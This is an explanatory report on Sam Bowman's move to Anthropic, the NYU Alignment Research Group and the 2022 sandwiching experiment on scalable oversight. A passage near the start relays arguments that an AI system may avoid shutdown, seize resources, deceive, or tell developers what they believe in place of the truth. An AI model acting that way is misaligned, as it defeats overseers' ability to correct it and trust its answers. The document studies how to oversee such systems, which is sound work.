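Bowman began a leave from NYU in the summer of 2022 and went to work at Anthropic. He was the senior author of the 2023 debate experiment and GPQA, which came out of NYU while he worked mainly at Anthropic. In November 2022, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic published their own sandwiching experiment.

### Why Bowman started the Alignment Research Group

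Bowman announced ARG in a 2022 post on NYU's website, written within a few months of joining Anthropic. Bowman argued that language models were improving faster than most academics admitted. Models had already matched people on most of the tests the field took seriously in 2018 or 2019. Much of this progress was accidental. For example, nobody had designed OpenAI's GPT-3 to be good at learning from a few examples, but it was. Bowman thought that another decade or so at this pace could plausibly produce systems that match people at most language use, reasoning and planning.

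Bowman described dangers both from how people might use AI and from the systems themselves. A government could use AI to assign the equivalent of one censor or intelligence agent to every citizen, and the owners of AI systems could gain a destabilizing share of wealth and power. A system that pursues almost any goal far enough also has reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, by deception if necessary.

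Bowman uses reinforcement learning from human feedback to illustrate why this is hard to prevent. If developers train a model to be truthful, a model with little grasp of its situation will probably learn something like "try to tell the truth", but one that understands who its developers are may learn to say whatever they believe. Both would get good ratings, and their answers would differ only on questions the developers get wrong, where oversight is most needed.

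Bowman thought people could respond either by stopping all research, anywhere, that could lead to powerful AI, or by making sure that everyone who builds it does so responsibly. Bowman preferred the second option because a worldwide halt would need unprecedented coordination and surveillance and would give up much of the benefit. Bowman estimated that only a couple of hundred people were working on the problem, with about 0.1% as much money as was going into faster AI progress.

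About a dozen researchers joined ARG at the start. They planned to work on debate and related methods, on sandwiching, and on whether a model trained to be truthful about easy questions stays truthful about harder ones. They also wanted to know how far a model's written reasoning can differ from what it actually does. The post mentions Open Philanthropy as a funder but not the Schmidts, whose support the 2023 papers still acknowledge.

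### From sabbatical to long-term leave

Bowman's move to Anthropic began as a sabbatical for the 2022–23 academic year, according to AISafety.info's *What is Sam Bowman researching?*. Princeton University's *AI Safety*, the listing for a February 2023 talk, identifies Bowman as "of the NYU Alignment Research Group and Anthropic". David Rein, then a researcher in the NYU group, spoke about scalable oversight at the same event.

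The two jobs also shared a research program. In a talk that December, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) described work with collaborators at both places. They aimed to get reliable answers from language models to factual questions that no person could otherwise answer.

The sabbatical then grew longer. According to an older version of Bowman's NYU page, the leave ran from "2022 through at least 2025", and Bowman was still advising research at NYU but not taking new students. By March 2025, Bowman was leading a research division at Anthropic. Bowman's current page describes the arrangement as a "long-term leave".

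According to *Sam Bowman*, his profile at MATS, a mentoring program for AI safety researchers, Bowman now leads a group at Anthropic that works on AI alignment and welfare, with a focus on evaluation. Welfare here means the well-being of AI systems, if they have any.

### The sandwiching experiment

When Bowman joined Anthropic, Cotra's sandwiching proposal was a year old and untested. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned it into a research plan and reported a small first trial.

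The plan depends on distinguishing capability from alignment. A model is capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as some extra training on good examples, would make it do the task well. It is misaligned if it is capable of the task but does it badly when simply asked. Sandwiching measures how much of this gap people can close without expert help.

The plan has three roles:

- The experts can do the task and judge others' work on it.
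- The model has most of the necessary knowledge but does not use it reliably.
- The non-experts understand the task and want to do it well, but lack some of the knowledge or skill. They may use the model however they like, but may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written.

Cotra's own example was medical advice. A group without medical training would try to get only sound advice from GPT-3, without asking a doctor or looking anything up. GPT-3 had learned from a great deal of both medical research and nonsense.

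The work proceeds in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts adjust the model or how they use it until they think it performs well. The experts then compare the result with what they could have achieved by supervising the model themselves. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the method and repeat the exercise until they can tell whether any method of that type is good enough and, if not, how badly it fails. They want a method that lets non-experts succeed on the first attempt, without waiting for the experts' evaluation.

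#### The two simplifications and the test

Bowman and colleagues simplified this plan in two ways. They kept the model fixed, so participants could talk to it but could not retrain it or look inside it. They also replaced the experts with multiple-choice questions that had known answers. This made grading easy, but the researchers could no longer measure how well an expert would have done with the same model.

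The model was an Anthropic assistant with 52 billion parameters. One task was MMLU, a set of questions drawn largely from practice exams for students and professionals. In the other, QuALITY, participants had five minutes to answer a question about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

Surge AI, a data-labeling company, recruited five people for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it, never searching the web. Without the assistant, one person in each group scored far higher than the other four, with 84% on MMLU against their average of 57%, and 89% on QuALITY against 49%. Bowman and colleagues excluded both people because someone who outscores the model can't stand in for a supervisor who knows less than it does.

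| Who answered | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| People alone, weighted vote | 66% | 50% |
| Model, simply asked | 57% | 59% |
| Model, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, from earlier estimates | 90% | 94% |

To get its best result, the model generated 20 separate chains of reasoning for each question, and a second model, trained on human preferences, selected one. On MMLU, the prompt also began with five solved questions.

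People working with the model beat its best result by about 10 points on both tasks. They could not have done this by copying its answers, so they must have caught some of its mistakes and added their own knowledge or judgment.

#### How people got better answers

According to their notes, participants learned on MMLU to trust the assistant's facts but not its arithmetic or long arguments. Many asked for definitions before showing it the question, or asked it separately whether each option was true or false. About twice per question, participants pressed a button that cleared the assistant's memory of the conversation, which helped because the assistant tended to stick to its earlier answers.

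On QuALITY, participants asked the assistant for quotations and then searched the story to check them. They needed to do this because its answers could be wrong. When one participant asked whether a character named Dennis ever gets mugged, the assistant said yes and then described a space battle with no mugging in it.

To compute the weighted vote, the researchers assigned each person's stated confidence to the option that person chose and split the remainder equally among the other three. They then multiplied the four people's probabilities for each option and took the option with the highest product. With this method, one very confident person can outvote three hesitant ones. If three people choose B at 42% confidence and the fourth chooses A at 99%, A wins because its product is 0.193³ × 0.99, or about 0.0072, while B's is 0.42³ × 0.0033, or about 0.0002.

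Sandwiching requires unaided people to score clearly below the model, but on MMLU four of them voting together scored 66%, the same as the model at its best. The assistant raised their joint score by 12 points. With 100 questions in each condition, the standard error of that difference is about 6 points, so the gain is just short of conventional significance. On QuALITY the gain was 36 points, far too large to be due to chance.

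#### Limits of the result

Participants in the experiment saw the correct answer after each question, an important difference from real oversight. Bowman and colleagues allowed this so that people could learn which strategies worked. Someone supervising a system more capable than any expert would have no such feedback and would have to judge unaided when a method had become reliable. But the feedback doesn't seem to have taught participants much, as average accuracy rose by only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

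Overconfidence was a bigger problem. With the assistant, the vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. About 16 of the group's 22 mistakes on MMLU were therefore made at maximum confidence, as were about 11 of its 14 mistakes on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues sometimes saw participants accept plausible-sounding false claims from the assistant, because the participants knew little about the subject and had few ways to check. The researchers concluded that the method was not good enough for high-stakes use.

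They give several other reasons for caution. Excluding the two top scorers made it harder to see cases where the assistant was no help. Multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the model's training had in effect prepared it for the task, but oversight will matter most on work unlike anything in that training. Participants could also draw only on what the assistant told them when asked, which may not be everything the model had learned.

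The assistant was also trying to be helpful, even when it was wrong. Bowman and colleagues suggested debate as a harder test, since a debater assigned the wrong answer has a reason to mislead. The 2023 experiment at NYU used debate to test its judges.

#### Who paid for the experiment

According to the paper, its authors did the work at Anthropic, except for three people at Surge AI and one independent researcher who later joined Anthropic. The acknowledgements thank the participants and several colleagues for comments, among them Cotra and Julian Michael, but no outside funder. The paper therefore gives no grounds for crediting the Schmidt gift with the experiment. The experiment is connected to NYU intellectually, through its use of QuALITY and a time limit that roughly followed those in the NYU studies.

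### What became of the NYU group

Bowman's own page dates the leadership of ARG to 2022–24. Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman*, a recent first-person biography, includes the phrase "When I was active at NYU". But in a notice of July 30, 2026, NYU (2026) still named Bowman as one of the group's three leaders, with the computer scientists He He and Mengye Ren. Bowman remains on the faculty while on leave, so the university may have reused an old description. He He and Ren probably run the group.

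The notice announced a gift from Microsoft, which had chosen ARG for its External Red Team Alliance, a program that supports outside research on AI safety and security. Microsoft gave the group $25,000 to use as it liked. The amount and date of this gift are public, unlike those of the Schmidt gift. The money would cover about a fifth of the cost of a dataset like GPQA, or a little over three months of the $90,000 minimum salary in NYU Alignment Research Group's 2023 job advertisement, *Postdoc/Research Scientist Position in Language Model Alignment*.

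The junior authors of the debate and GPQA papers have spread out:

- Julian Michael, first author of the 2023 debate paper, ran a safety lab at the data company Scale AI and now works on AI safety at Meta, according to Michael's web page.
- David Rein, first author of GPQA, is a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode, is an interview with Rein about that work.
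- Alicia Parrish, first author of the 2022 debate papers, is a research scientist at Google, according to Google Research's *Alicia Vail Parrish*.
- Asa Cooper Stickland, a GPQA author and former postdoc with Bowman, is at the UK AI Security Institute, according to Stickland's page.
- Richard Yuanzhe Pang, first author of QuALITY and an author of GPQA, finished a PhD in 2024 and went to Meta.
- Vishakh Padmakumar, an author of all three debate papers, is at Stanford, according to Padmakumar's social media account.
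- Betty Li Hou, a GPQA author, is still a PhD student at NYU and spent the summer of 2026 as a fellow at Stanford, according to Stanford RegLab's *Betty Hou*.
- Jackson Petty, an author of both 2023 papers, is a PhD student in linguistics at NYU, according to the GitHub profile jopetty.

None of these eight joined Bowman at Anthropic. Three work at companies that develop AI models, three at universities, one at a nonprofit and one in government.

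### The argument over moves to AI companies

Bowman argued for such moves in the post that launched ARG. Bowman wrote that for powerful AI to go well, every group that could build it must understand and use good alignment methods, and that knowledge kept in universities does not achieve this. Bowman therefore recommended safety jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, as well as at a nonprofit and a university lab. Bowman acknowledged that some of these organizations were plausibly doing some of the most dangerous work in the field, but thought that if they were hiring people for safety, it was worth helping those people succeed.

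Companies also have better models to study. In the same post Bowman complained that academics often drew conclusions from older systems, or from ones small enough to run on a university's computers. The 2023 job advertisement listed "30+ high-end GPUs on a good day", plus some cloud computing. That is enough to experiment on existing models but far too little to train a leading one. Most people credited on the sandwiching paper are listed because they helped develop unpublished models or infrastructure that the experiment used. Bowman could hardly have run the same study from NYU without Anthropic's cooperation.

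The same fact supports the case against. Researchers elsewhere could not repeat the experiment on that model unless Anthropic let them, and a company can withdraw access or decline to publish. A researcher who evaluates an employer's models also has a conflict of interest that a professor does not have. Microsoft, itself a large AI developer, gives independence as a reason for funding universities. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who leads its AI red team, said in the NYU notice that universities "continue to play a critical role" in AI safety. A group that depends on companies' gifts is less independent, but Microsoft's $25,000 came with no conditions and gives the company little influence over ARG.

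Universities also train researchers whom other organizations hire. Rein and Stickland, who both worked on oversight at NYU, now work at organizations that test AI models from outside the companies. NYU lost some of its capacity to train more such researchers when Bowman stopped taking students. AI companies also attract people from outside universities. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced a move from one of ARG's funders to a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude.

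NYU lost little at first from Bowman's move. The debate experiment and GPQA both appeared during the leave, while Bowman was still advising and students and postdocs were doing much of the work. The loss probably came later, as those people left and Bowman took no new students to replace them.
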